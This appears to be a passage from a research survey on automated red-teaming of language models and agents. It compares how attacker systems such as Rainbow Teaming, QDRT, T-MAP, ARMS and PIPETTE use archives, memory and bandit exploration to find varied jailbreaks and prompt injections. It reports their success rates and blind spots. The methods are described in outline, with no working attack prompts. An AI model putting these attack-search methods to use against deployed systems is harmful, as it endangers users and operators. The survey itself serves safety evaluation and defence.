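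GPT-4 checked only whether a response was unsafe. Llama Guard also checked whether the response violated the cell's own risk category. By Llama Guard's judgments, the attack success rate against Llama 2-chat 7B was 95%. Neither judge checked whether the prompt used the cell's attack style.

### How the same attack can fill many cells

The categories overlap, so a prompt that works in one cell may need only small changes to work in another. Rainbow Teaming therefore rejects a rewritten prompt if its wording is too close to its parent's, which removes about 24% of candidates. Without this filter, the attack success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike, with Self-BLEU rising from 0.42 to 0.79.

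The filter compares a new prompt's wording only with its parent's. A reworded version of the same attack can pass, and so can a prompt that closely resembles one in a third cell.

Reusing prompts across cells also makes the method more effective. Samvelyan and colleagues tested one version that ignored the archive and wrote every prompt from scratch, and another that took each new prompt's parent from the cell it was meant to fill. Both had a lower ASR than the full method. In a separate test, the attacker looked for trivia questions that the target would answer wrongly. It filled 97% of the cells when it used the archive, compared with 90% when it wrote every question from scratch. The questions were also more varied with the archive, with a Self-BLEU of 0.50 compared with 0.60.

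The type of judge also mattered. When the archive replaced prompts according to Llama Guard's score instead of a comparison of responses, the ASR rose as measured by Llama Guard but fell as measured by GPT-4. The attacker had learned to satisfy Llama Guard in particular. Scores also quickly reached their maximum of 1, after which new prompts could almost never replace the ones already stored.

Samvelyan and colleagues then trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse prompts from 12 archives. The attack success rate on prompts from three other archives fell from 92% to 0.3%, but it reached 39% when they ran Rainbow Teaming again on the retrained model. The second run used the same grid, so it had found new attacks for combinations that the first archives had already filled. One working prompt per cell fell far short of showing all the ways the model could fail there.

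### The family without a cell

Suppose the attacker finds an attack from a third family, C, that scores 0.7. The grid has cells only for A and B, so the system must file the attack under one of them. In A's cell, the new attack loses to one that scores 0.8, and the system discards it. In B's cell, it replaces a lower-scoring attack, so the cell labelled B now holds an attack from C. Both cells are full either way, so the archive's measured coverage is complete.

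The grid protects only the distinctions its designer drew, and estimating how many families have no cell takes a different method.

A second axis makes C's loss less certain. If it divides attacks into ten risk categories, A has ten cells, and C could take any cell where A is weak. But C would still be stored under A's label, and a stronger A could replace it at any time.

According to *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors* (2019), researchers usually choose these features by hand, and the choice determines which families of solutions the search explores. Published grids for attacks differ. Rainbow Teaming's ten styles include neither plain requests nor ciphers, and its ten risk categories leave out privacy. Its developers, Samvelyan and colleagues, list the fixed categories as a limitation and suggest discovering them automatically.

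Each added axis spreads the same number of candidates over more cells. Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016) point out in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive* that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Rainbow Teaming averages between 320 and 640 candidates per cell. A third axis with ten categories would cut that to between 32 and 64, and a fourth of the same size would cut it to between about 3 and 6.

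### Storing more in each cell

A MAP-Elites cell forgets an attack as soon as a better one arrives. Three later systems store more, in different ways.

*Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) gives each cell a short history. Whenever a prompt wins a place in a cell, a language model writes a critique of how well it worked. The cell keeps the last three prompts with their critiques, and the attacker model reads them the next time it writes for that cell. This doesn't help Family C, because the history includes only prompts that won a place.

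Against Llama 2-chat 7B, Ruby Teaming's archive reached an attack success rate of 74%, compared with 54% for the researchers' own version of Rainbow Teaming. The original Rainbow Teaming reached 92%. Toh and colleagues attribute the gap between the two versions mainly to their attacker model, which had 7 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, though they also used a different judge and different risk categories. Keeping a history helped this small attacker model, but a larger one may need it less.

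Ruby Teaming's successes were also spread more evenly over the 11 risk categories than Rainbow Teaming's. Shannon's evenness index, which is 1 when every category has an equal share, rose from 0.89 to 0.95, and Simpson's diversity index rose from 0.87 to 0.90. Most of the gain in evenness comes from one category, specialised advice, where Rainbow Teaming had no successes and Ruby Teaming had seven out of ten. If Ruby Teaming had also found none there, its evenness would have been about 0.91. Both indices cover only risk categories, not attack styles.

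Having more past prompts per cell did not reliably raise the attack success rate. After 1,000 iterations, the rate was 62% with two prompts, 65% with three and 49% with four. The 16-point drop may be partly chance.

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) adds every prompt that scores above 0.6 to the cell's list, so prompts in the same cell no longer displace one another. In the example, C, at 0.7, would stay on the list with A, while B, at exactly 0.6, would be left out. C would still be an unlabelled entry on A's list, so someone would have to read the list to notice it.

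The longer lists also change which attacks become parents. The system draws parents uniformly from all stored prompts, so a cell with 900 prompts supplies nine times as many parents as a cell with 100. The system still chooses the destination cell uniformly, but the prompts that the attacker model rewrites come increasingly from the families that succeed most often.

RainbowPlus collected 10,418 unique prompts against Ministral-8B, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. That contrast mostly reflects capacity, since Rainbow Teaming stores one prompt per cell. Dang and colleagues therefore also tested versions that keep only one prompt per cell for scoring. On Llama-3.1-8B, with starting prompts from one dataset, the results were:

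| Method | ASR |
|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming, as rerun by Dang and colleagues | 35.9% |
| RainbowPlus, all stored prompts | 71.1% |
| RainbowPlus, median-scoring prompt in each cell | 73.1% |
| RainbowPlus, best-scoring prompt in each cell | 88.7% |

The median version shows that the lead doesn't depend on picking the best of many. But RainbowPlus also replaced the comparison of responses with a classifier's score, so the lead can't be credited entirely to the longer lists. The classifier was a small version of Llama Guard 3, and a larger version measured the final ASR. If the two make the same mistakes, some of the successes may be false alarms of the kind that appeared when Rainbow Teaming used Llama Guard's score. The baseline was again weak, with an ASR between 3% and 14% on Gemma-2-9b when it used a 3-billion-parameter attacker model.

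RainbowPlus had an average attack success rate of 81.1% across twelve target models on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Its variety score of about 0.84 is 1 minus a Self-BLEU score that compares single words, so it measures only variety in wording.

### A replay buffer for every cell

Attackers that learn by training can also use a grid. Wang and colleagues developed QDRT, which replaces the usual single replay buffer with 154 separate ones, one for each cell in a grid of 14 risk categories by 11 attack styles. The styles include the plain request, which Rainbow Teaming left out. A full buffer drops its least harmful prompt, so a new prompt can displace only prompts in its own cell.

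QDRT trains four attackers and divides the styles among them. At each step, an attacker receives a cell and writes a prompt for it. Its reward is the product of three probabilities: that the response is unsafe, that the response falls in the requested risk category, and that the prompt uses the requested style. A successful attack of the wrong kind therefore gets a low reward. Unlike Rainbow Teaming, QDRT uses judge models to assign each prompt to a cell.

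| Attacker | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Ruby Teaming | 58% | 82% | 54% |
| REINFORCE | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| GFlowNet | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| QDRT | 96% | 98% | 98% |

These are percentages of cells filled, and Wang and colleagues count a cell as filled if it holds any prompt, even one that fails. Their second measure, the QD-Score, is the sum of the harmfulness scores of every cell's best prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, QDRT scored 102.2 and the GFlowNet attacker scored 80.2, which average 0.69 and 0.70 per filled cell. QDRT's advantage on that target came entirely from filling more cells, since its best attacks were no stronger on average.

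QDRT was also the only trained attacker in the table whose reward depended on the grid used to score it. The GFlowNet attacker still filled about three quarters of the cells without being rewarded for it. Rainbow and Ruby Teaming had a different disadvantage, because they started from the original benchmark prompts while the trained attackers started from an improved set.

Much of QDRT's gain appeared before reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning the attacker model on example attacks filled 60% of the cells on Llama-3.1-8B, and naming the cell in each training instruction raised this to 75%. In a smaller test, adding the separate buffers to a group of otherwise ordinary GFlowNet attackers also raised both coverage and QD-Score.

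When another language model relabelled the attack styles, QDRT's QD-Score on Llama-3.1-8B fell only to 96.2, still well ahead of the GFlowNet attacker's 71.7. The result therefore doesn't depend on how one judge labels the styles, but it could still depend on which styles are on the list. Wang and colleagues leave that test to future work.

### Full cells, repeated actions

*T-MAP* (2026) applies a grid to agents, whose failures are actions such as sending a message or changing a file. Its archive has eight risk categories and eight attack styles. An attack counts as realised only if the agent's tool calls carry out the whole harmful task.

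The attacker also has a second memory outside the grid. For each pair of tools, this memory records how often the agent succeeded or failed when using one after the other, and why. The attacker model reads this record along with a comparison of the parent's success and the destination cell's failure, so a tool sequence learned in one cell can guide attacks in any other.

The researchers tested GPT-5-mini in five settings: running code, Slack, Gmail, a web browser and a file system. Each attacker wrote 300 prompts per setting. The table shows averages.

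| Attacker | Cells with a realised attack | Distinct successful tool sequences | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated independent attempts | 10.0% | 6.0 | 0.32 |
| Refining each cell's own prompt | 15.6% | 9.2 | 0.30 |
| Evolution in the style of Rainbow Teaming | 32.5% | 12.8 | 0.45 |
| T-MAP | 57.8% | 21.8 | 0.25 |

The researchers also mapped the archive, colouring each cell by how far its attack got. The first two attackers succeeded in only a few small regions. The Rainbow-style attacker spread more widely, but most of its cells held attacks that the agent only partly carried out. T-MAP found realised attacks across much of the archive.

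*T-MAP* nevertheless warns that archive coverage is "not a definitive measure of true diversity", because an attacker could present one sequence of tool calls in many styles. Its own results show some of this repetition. On average across settings, T-MAP realised attacks in 57.8% of its 64 cells, or 37 cells, but found only about 22 distinct successful sequences among all its prompts. At least 15 of the realised attacks must therefore have repeated a sequence from another cell. The Rainbow-style attacker had nearly the same ratio, with 13 sequences to about 21 realised cells, so T-MAP found more sequences mainly because it succeeded in more cells.

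(Two attacks with the same sequence can still do different harm, for example by sending different emails.)

In a separate comparison, removing the record of tool pairs reduced attack success much more than variety. The share of realised attacks fell from 58.4% to 45.7%, while the number of distinct sequences fell from 23.9 to 21.4.

### When every attack scores the same

Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, kept an archive of attacks in a grid of 216 cells, defined by six strategies, six encodings and six ranges of prompt length. Each attack combines a strategy, such as role-play or a hypothetical, with an encoding that disguises the text, and fixed templates turn the combination into a prompt. Every attack carries the same placeholder request, so the search covers different techniques, and the grid has no axis for failure categories.

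The search filled 36 of 216 cells (16.7%) and stopped finding new ones after about 20 of its 30 generations. Mitra takes this plateau as a sign that the budget was large enough. However, 36 is also the exact number of strategy and encoding pairs. With fixed templates and a single request, each pair may produce prompts of roughly one length, so most of the other 180 cells would be impossible to fill. The low percentage would then be due more to using length as an axis than to any weakness in the search.

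On GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best attacks scored 0.8, and all of those listed used an encoding. Several used a cipher, a type of attack with no cell of its own in Rainbow Teaming's grid. It is unclear what 0.8 means, because the method section defines only 0 for a refusal, 0.4 for an ambiguous reply and 1 for compliance. The judge, which looked for stock refusal phrases, also misclassified about 12% of a sample of 50 replies.

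Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies scored 0.4 for every strategy. MAP-Elites replaces a stored attack only with a higher-scoring one, so each cell kept the first attack to score 0.4. The scores didn't distinguish attacks that were closer to working. A judge with finer grades might have helped guide the search, and Mitra doesn't conclude that the model resists all such attacks.

### Groups without a preset grid

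If the designer's categories are the problem, the system could form groups from the attacks themselves. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) tested two ways of forming these groups, which they call species.

The leader–follower method groups prompts that are within a set distance of a leader, which is the highest-scoring prompt in the group. The density method links any two prompts that are close enough and puts everything connected by links into one group. Suppose four prompts lie at positions 0, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.24 on a line, and the distance limit is 0.10. With leaders at 0 and 0.16, the leader–follower method makes two groups of two. The density method makes one group of four, although its ends are 0.24 apart.

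The attacker mostly picks parents from the same group, and mixes groups when progress stalls. A group that goes seven generations without improving no longer supplies parents, which limits how long one successful group can dominate.

Shelar and Desell also compared two measures of distance, one based on embeddings and the other on a language model's estimate of whether two prompts imply each other. They ran each combination ten times against Llama 3.1-8B, with 2,000 prompts per run. They also tested an attacker without groups. A moderation classifier scored the responses. The table gives medians.

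| Grouping method | Distance measure | Groups at the end | Average score of the best 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader–follower | Embeddings | 89 | 0.69 |
| Density | Embeddings | 55 | 0.80 |
| Leader–follower | Implication | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Density | Implication | 2 | 0.80 |
| None | None | None | 0.60 |

The density method had a higher median than leader–follower with both measures, but runs varied widely. The 95% intervals for its advantage were −0.113 to 0.215 with embeddings and −0.004 to 0.315 with implication. Both include zero, so neither establishes a difference.

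The best 50 prompts became less varied during the search in every configuration, and neither grouping method consistently slowed this decline. Having more groups did not reliably make the best prompts more varied, and the configuration that ended with only two groups tied for the highest score.

The distance measure had a clearer effect on what the groups contained. On a fixed set of 3,139 prompts, the density method with embeddings put 1.7% of grouped prompts with others on a different topic. With implication, the figure was 80.6%, because chains of links joined unrelated prompts into one huge group. The designer therefore still influenced the groups after the grid was removed, by choosing the distance measure and cut-off.

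Family C could get its own group under this scheme only if its prompts are far enough from family A's by the chosen measure. Beutel and colleagues found that embeddings of whole prompts depend strongly on topic, so two families of attack on the same topic could easily end up in the same group.

At scores of 0.9 and above, the density method with embeddings had 21 groups covering 20 topics. With implication, it had 70 ungrouped prompts covering seven topics, and 34 of those prompts came from a single starting prompt. Shelar and Desell labelled only topics, so the 20 topics could still share a few attack families.

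## How do attackers that look up past cases decide what to try next?

A grid gives each kind of attack a place in memory, but the attacker still has to use what is stored there. Some recent attackers store many past test cases, or running statistics on named attack methods, and look up whatever resembles the current test. If the lookup never returns an entry, that entry has no effect on what the attacker tries next, even though it is still in memory.

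### Past cases and running success rates

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker that chooses from a library of attack methods. People wrote the first four methods, and a second agent added eight more, mostly by reading research papers. For each test case, a language model picks a method. If the attack fails, the model picks another method to apply on top of the first.

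The memory has three parts:

- a long-term store of past test cases and the methods chosen for them;
- running figures for each method, covering its success rate, its cost in queries and how often the attacker has used it;
- a short-term record of the methods already tried on the current case.

When a new case arrives, the system uses embeddings to find similar past cases and the methods that worked on them. It also calculates success rates for combinations of methods, and the selector reads these rates before choosing.

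Zhou and colleagues tested what the memory contributes by attacking GPT-4o with requests from HarmBench. The full system succeeded on 69% of requests, using 16 queries for each. Without the memory, it succeeded on 43% and needed 24 queries. With methods chosen at random, it succeeded on 12%. Even without the memory, the selector beat random choice by 31 percentage points, presumably because the language model could already match methods to requests to some extent. The test did not measure whether the memory made the attacks more or less varied.

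### A store of successes only

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *RedCodeAgent*, built an attacker for code agents, which are models that write and run programs. It stores only the test cases that ended in success. Each entry holds the risk scenario, a description of the task, every step the attacker took and its closing reflection on the attempt. For a new task, the system gives each entry a score:

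S = similarity of scenarios + similarity of descriptions − ρ × number of steps

Both similarities are cosine similarities between embeddings, and ρ is normally 0.02. The attacker reads the three entries with the highest scores.

The last term favours quick successes. If two entries match the new task equally well but one took two steps and the other ten, the ten-step entry scores 0.16 lower. As short successes accumulate, the methods that took longest to find can drop out of the top three. Against one target, about 9% of successes took more than four steps.

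A store without failed cases also can't show how reliable a method is. A method that worked in 9 of 90 cases leaves nine entries, while one that worked in all three of its cases leaves three, so the less reliable method has more chances to be retrieved.

Guo and colleagues ran 810 test cases, 30 for each of 27 risk scenarios, against two code agents:

| Memory | ASR on OpenCodeInterpreter | ASR on ReAct |
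|---|---|---|
| Separate for each scenario | 72.5% | 75.9% |
| Shared, cases in random order | 70.3% | 77.8% |
| None, cases in the same random order | 61.2% | 68.0% |

Memory raised the attack success rate by nine or ten percentage points, which is more than chance would easily produce with this many cases. Other changes had little effect. Retrieving five entries instead of one raised the rate from 68.8% to 70.5%, and starting with 36 stored successes gave 70.9%, compared with 72.5% when starting with an empty memory.

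More surprisingly, the ASR was higher at ρ = 1 (73.7%) than when length didn't count at all (70.1%). At ρ = 1, a single extra step cancels out a perfect match between scenarios, so the system mostly retrieves the shortest successes. Close matching may therefore contribute less than the design suggests, at least when each scenario has its own memory and even a poor match is on the right subject. The reported results again include no measure of variety.

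### How early luck becomes policy

Suppose an attacker has two methods, A and B, and each succeeds half the time on average. It tries each once. A fails and B succeeds, so their observed success rates are 0% and 100%. A greedy attacker always picks the method with the higher observed rate, so it picks B. Later failures pull B's rate down towards 50%, but its early success keeps the rate above zero. A's rate stays at 0% because the attacker never tries it again.

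In three runs out of four, the attacker permanently abandons one of two equally good methods. In half of all runs, one method succeeds on its first trial and the other fails. In another quarter, both fail and the chooser picks between them at random until one succeeds, which leaves the other with no successes. The overall ASR is still about 50%, so an evaluator who looks only at that figure will see nothing wrong.

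An epsilon-greedy chooser picks at random with probability ε and otherwise follows the greedy rule. With ε = 0.1, A gets 5% of the turns while B leads. The chance that A gets no trial in the next 100 turns is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If A's next two trials succeed, its record becomes two out of three, which would put it ahead of B once B's rate has settled near 50%.

Epsilon-greedy picks at random just as often whether a method has had one trial or a thousand. A bandit algorithm can direct its exploration better. (The name comes from slot machines, where a gambler has to learn which one pays best while playing.) One common rule adds an exploration bonus to each method's success rate:

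success rate + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of trials so far and n is the number for that method. Suppose method A has failed once, and method B has succeeded, failed and succeeded again. After these four trials, A scores 0 + 1.67 and B scores 0.67 + 0.96, or 1.63, so A gets the fifth trial even though it failed its only one. If A keeps failing, its bonus shrinks and its turns become rarer, but they never stop.

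AutoRedTeamer tries to limit the effect of early luck by instructing its selector, in the prompt, to prefer methods with fewer than ten attempts over the method with the best record so far. Ten trials make it unlikely that a working method will be shut out entirely, but a method that works half the time still has a 17% chance of succeeding three times or fewer. The success rates also aren't quite comparable, because a method that the selector uses as a fallback is tried mostly on cases where others have failed.

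Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the learned rates may not match the real ones, and they retested the ten best combinations on the whole benchmark. The best reached 83%. A retest like this can show that a combination was just lucky, but it leaves out any good combination whose poor early results kept it out of the top ten.

### A memory designed against mode collapse

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMS*, call mode collapse a persistent fault of automated red teaming and designed their attacker's memory to prevent it. The attacker, ARMs, tests models that accept images as well as text and can combine 17 attack strategies. Its memory is a grid of risk categories and strategies, and each cell keeps the most harmful attempt for that combination, much as in Rainbow Teaming.

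For each new request, ARMs usually retrieves the three stored attempts whose risk category and request are most similar to the current ones. If all three come from the same category, they use three different main strategies, because the memory holds only one attempt per main strategy in each category. But the retrieval score doesn't account for how often the attacker has used a strategy. If a category had stored attempts for all 17 strategies, 14 would go unread, and the same 14 could go unread every time a similar request came up.

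ARMs also uses an epsilon-greedy rule. With probability ε it works without retrieved examples, and ε falls as the run goes on:

ε = 0.1 + 0.9 · e^−(i − 1)

where i is the number of the current request. Chen and colleagues intend this to force broad exploration before the attacker starts relying on memory. With these settings, though, the early phase is very short. ε is 1 for the first request, 0.43 for the second, 0.22 for the third and 0.12 by the fifth. Over the 60 requests in one of their tests, the attacker would work without memory only seven or eight times on average. Even then, it follows its own judgement instead of picking a strategy at random, so it may never reach a neglected one.

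They varied the memory settings in attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark:

| Setting | ASR |
|---|---|
| Three retrieved attempts, ε falling (the default) | 95.2% |
| Seven retrieved attempts | 85.6% |
| No retrieved attempts | 89.4% |
| ε fixed at 1 | 86.0% |

The last two settings should be equivalent, because neither gives the attacker any of its memory. Their results still differ by 3.4 points, which is a rough measure of the noise. The default's lead of six to nine points is therefore probably real but not precisely measured. Retrieving seven attempts was no better than retrieving none, so more memory does not always help.

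A memory built on one target can also bias the attack on another. When ARMs attacked GPT-4o with a memory built against Claude 3.7, its ASR on StrongREJECT was 86.9%, compared with 93.1% when it started fresh. Chen and colleagues suggest that the old memory biased it towards what had worked on Claude. On requests based on the EU AI Act, however, the Claude memory raised the ASR from 76.9% to 81.5%.

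ARMs produced more varied attacks than its rivals. The average cosine distance between its attacks was 0.423, compared with 0.216 for X-Teaming, a text-only attacker. Part of that gap may come from ARMs' use of images and its wider choice of strategies. The memory tests report only attack success rate, so they don't show whether the memory design reduces mode collapse.

### Exploring hundreds of millions of combinations

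The clearest evidence on exploration comes from *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which measured both success and variety. Its system starts from a public collection of 50,500 harmful queries and 13,311 tactics. Each instruction to the attacker model pairs a query with a tactic, which gives about 672 million possible combinations. WildTeaming, the earlier system that supplied the collection, pairs them at random.

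No attacker could keep a separate success rate for each pair. Zymet and colleagues instead train a small neural network, with 2,201 weights, to predict success from the embeddings of the query and the tactic. A success then raises the prediction for similar pairs as well. On each turn, the system does the following:

1. It draws 500 pairs at random.
2. For each pair, the network gives an expected reward and an uncertainty, which is larger where it has seen few similar pairs.
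3. The system draws a random score from a normal distribution with that mean and spread, and uses the pair with the highest score.
4. The judge's verdict becomes a new training example for the network.

The attacker chooses which pair to try next by Thompson sampling, a bandit method that draws a random score for each pair from a spread around its prediction and picks the highest. A little-tried pair with a modest prediction has a wide spread, so it sometimes gets the highest score. One setting controls how wide the spreads are, and therefore how much the attacker explores.

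The system also prevents the attacker from reusing any pair that has succeeded, so the attacker can benefit from a success only by trying something similar.

The table shows 10,000 trials against Mistral-7B, with the variety measures covering successful attacks only:

| | Random pairs | More exploration | Less exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Different queries | 2,408 | 3,021 | 2,613 |
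| Different tactics | 2,293 | 2,904 | 4,068 |
| Average similarity of queries | 0.168 | 0.152 | 0.237 |
| Average similarity of attacks | 0.271 | 0.270 | 0.336 |

With more exploration, the attacker found 44% more successes than random pairing, and they were no less varied by these measures. With less exploration, it found more than twice as many as random pairing, but they were more alike. The pattern was the same on two larger Llama models. On Llama-3-70B, for example, the attack success rate was 8.8% with random pairs, 15.5% with more exploration, and 45.0% with less.

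The block on repeats did not prevent this narrowing. The less exploratory attacker's 5,673 successes used only 2,613 different queries, so on average it succeeded with each of those queries about twice, changing the tactic each time. It could also move to a new query on nearly the same subject.

Averages over the whole run understate how narrow the attacker became. In its first 500 successes, the average similarity between queries was 0.147, about the same as for the more exploratory attacker. By the end it had risen to 0.332, while the other attacker's had stayed near 0.16, so an evaluator who checked variety only early in the run would have missed the difference.

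The amount of exploration seems to matter more than the formula behind it. When Zymet and colleagues replaced Thompson sampling with an exploration bonus, the final attack success rate was about 75%, compared with 75% to 78% for Thompson sampling at low-exploration settings.

Putting three tactics in each instruction instead of one also made the less exploratory attacker's successful queries more varied. Their average similarity fell from 0.240 to 0.170, close to the 0.159 for random combination. The attacker's success rate fell from 56% to 37%, but its 3,711 successes in 10,000 trials against Llama-3.3-70B were about twice as many as random combination had.

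## Do these loops miss whole categories of failure?

An attacker that keeps succeeding in the same way may be overlooking other failures, or the target may have no others. A run against the pharmacy chatbot from the earlier example could fall short in three ways:

- The attacker never draws unsafe dosage advice, although the chatbot sometimes gives it and the evaluator listed it.
- The attacker causes every listed failure by posing as staff, and never learns that hiding instructions in an uploaded document works too.
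- The chatbot talks customers into buying medicine they don't need. Nobody listed that failure, so the judge doesn't check for it.

Memory policy is part of the search, and a better search could find a missed category or a missed family. It couldn't find an unlisted category, because the attacker gets no reward for reaching one. Any gap in the results is a miss only if the target actually fails there.

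### Attackers that settle in one category

Yun and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on listed categories. They ran several trained attackers, each a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, against the same four small chat models. The judge, Llama Guard 2, sorts harmful exchanges into 11 hazard categories, such as violent crime, privacy and hate.

Against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, each of the earlier methods converged on a single category. The REINFORCE attacker repeatedly asked how to get into a secure network, which falls under non-violent crime. A PPO attacker with a novelty reward varied its wording but stayed in the same category, because it kept asking about network weaknesses. The GFlowNet attacker found many ways to ask where somebody lives, which the judge classifies under privacy.

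These are real misses, because all the attackers had the same target. REINFORCE and PPO missed its privacy failures, and the GFlowNet attacker missed its failures on non-violent crime. The published examples are only five or six prompts per attacker, so each attacker may occasionally have produced prompts in other categories.

Embeddings did not reveal the problem. By average cosine distance, the PPO and GFlowNet attackers looked fairly diverse. Yun and colleagues therefore added a measure that ignores wording. Two attacks have a distance of 0 if the judge puts them in the same category, and 1 otherwise. If pᵢ is the share of attacks in category i, the average distance between two attacks drawn at random is

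1 − Σ pᵢ²

An attacker scores 0 if all its attacks fall in one category and 0.83 if they are divided evenly among six. If 90% fall in one category and 2% in each of five others, it scores only 0.19, although it still covers six categories.

### Clearing the attacker's memory between rounds

The method that Yun and colleagues propose, Active Attacks, removes the reward for staying in one place. It works in rounds:

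1. The attacker trains against the target, and every attack that scores above a threshold goes into a separate dataset.
2. After a set number of steps, the system trains the target to refuse everything in the dataset.
3. The system resets the attacker to its starting weights and empties the replay buffer.
4. The reset attacker starts work on the hardened target.

After the last round, an attacker trains to imitate all the stored prompts, whichever round they came from.

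The dataset permanently records successful attacks, but the attacker doesn't imitate them during the search. The dataset affects the search only through the target, which now refuses familiar attacks. A replay buffer would work against this because its rewards are out of date after the target changes, so an attack stored with a high score would keep steering the attacker towards requests that no longer work. Resetting the attacker's weights removes its learned tendency to repeat those requests. Tava's attackers kept their weights, and their attacks narrowed even though the target was learning to refuse, but the target updates were small.

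Active Attacks found successful prompts in 6 of the 11 categories. It made as many scored attempts as the other trained attackers and took about 6% longer than the GFlowNet attacker alone. Adding the same procedure to REINFORCE and PPO strengthened those attackers too, so the benefit doesn't depend on GFlowNets.

To compare the two methods directly, Yun and colleagues measured cross-attack success. They trained one copy of the target to refuse 1,024 prompts from the GFlowNet attacker, and another copy to refuse 1,024 prompts from Active Attacks. Then they attacked each copy with the other method's prompts. These success rates follow from the published defence rates:

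| Target | Active Attacks prompts, after training on GFlowNet prompts | GFlowNet prompts, after training on Active Attacks prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.28% | 0.07% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.80% | 0.00% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 26.17% | 0.65% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.32% | 0.26% |

Training on the GFlowNet prompts left a large gap on every target, while training on the Active Attacks prompts left almost none. The sizes of these gaps are rough, since the standard deviation over three seeds was 25.5 points for the 31.28% figure and 37 points for Gemma. Yun and colleagues highlight a ratio of about 440 to 1 on Qwen, which is so large mainly because 0.07% is close to zero. The ratio on Gemma is about 40 to 1.

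The Qwen copy trained on GFlowNet prompts refused 99.8% of the GFlowNet attacker's attacks. An evaluator who retested it with the same attacker would have thought the repair was nearly complete.

However, cross-attack success doesn't measure how many categories an attacker missed. The same 31% could come from one large category that the GFlowNet attacker missed or from several small ones. The comparison also changes the target, the attacker's weights and the buffer together, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from clearing the memory.

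### What the other five categories show

Active Attacks found no failures in five categories. The target may resist attacks there, the attacker may never have reached those categories, or the judge may have missed failures.

Results on other targets narrow down the possible explanations for one missing category. The published examples for Llama and Gemma include attacks about indiscriminate weapons, but those for Qwen do not. The attacker model could therefore write such prompts, and the judge could flag the replies. Either Qwen resists these requests or the runs against it didn't search far enough to find a prompt that works. Trying the Llama prompts on Qwen would be an easy check. A success would prove that the run had missed something, but if Qwen refused, a different prompt might still work.

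The diversity of the attacks stopped rising after about five rounds. The target may have had no other weaknesses that the attacker could find, but the resets could also explain the plateau. Each reset restores the attacker's original tendencies, so a kind of prompt that the original model almost never writes stays rare in every round.

Six may also be slightly too high. The Qwen example for specialised advice is a question about the standard treatment for tetanus. The target answered with ordinary medical information, but the judge counted the answer as harmful. A false alarm like this can fill a category, so a judge's mistakes can raise measured coverage as well as lower it.

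### More successes, weaker defence

An attacker can find failures in every category while using only one family of attacks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for missed attack families by training the target on the attacks an attacker found, then testing how well that training protected it.

The study tested two existing prompt injection attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against agents that use tools. Both attackers train with GRPO. Each attacked 560 task pairs, which combine a user's legitimate task with something the attacker wants the agent to do. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the pairs at least once during training, and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. PISmith also collected more successful attacks, 7,132 compared with 4,282.

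He and colleagues then trained agents to resist each collection, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the agent to copy actions from runs without an injection. They tested the agents with three attack methods not used in training. The table shows worst-case ASR, the highest of the three success rates. The last row is for the researchers' own attacker.

| Source of training attacks | Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | Llama-8B, fine-tuning |
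|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 27.5% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| PISmith | 47.5% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| PIPETTE | 20.0% | 2.5% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith had a higher attack success rate than RL-Hammer, but defenders built from the attacks it found were weaker in three of the four settings. The exception was Qwen3-4B with fine-tuning, where the worst-case attack success rate was 12.5% for the defender built from PISmith's attacks and 15.0% for the one built from RL-Hammer's.

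The test used only 40 task pairs, so the 20-point gap on Qwen3-4B amounts to eight pairs. In the other three settings, PISmith and RL-Hammer differ by only one or two pairs, which could easily be chance. He and colleagues also chose pairs on which simpler attacks had already beaten the undefended Qwen3-4B. The percentages therefore come from unusually vulnerable cases, although every defender faced the same ones.

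An attacker can have a higher success rate without finding a narrower range of failures. PIPETTE's attacker had the highest attack success rate of the three on both models, at 70.54% and 41.07%, and the failures it found produced the strongest defender every time.

### Scoring how familiar an attack is

He and colleagues suspected that PISmith's extra successes came from using the same few strategies on more tasks. RL-Hammer's developers had already reported that it could earn diversity rewards by changing letter case or adding irrelevant text. To look past differences in wording, He and colleagues built an explainability score to estimate how fully a set of known strategies explains a new attack.

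The first step is to build a dictionary of strategies from the attacks that worked. A language model reads each attack and describes how it diverts the agent, leaving out the specific task. For example, one strategy pretends that the user's task is already finished. An embedding model turns the descriptions into vectors, which form the columns of a matrix X. The system then looks for a dictionary D, whose columns are the basic strategies, and a table of weights Γ that minimise

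½ · ‖X − DΓ‖² + α · ‖Γ‖₁

The first term is the error in rebuilding each description from the dictionary. The second is the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes the system to use only a few strategies per description. PIPETTE's dictionary has 32 columns. The weights let one attack combine several strategies, whereas a grid would force it into a single cell.

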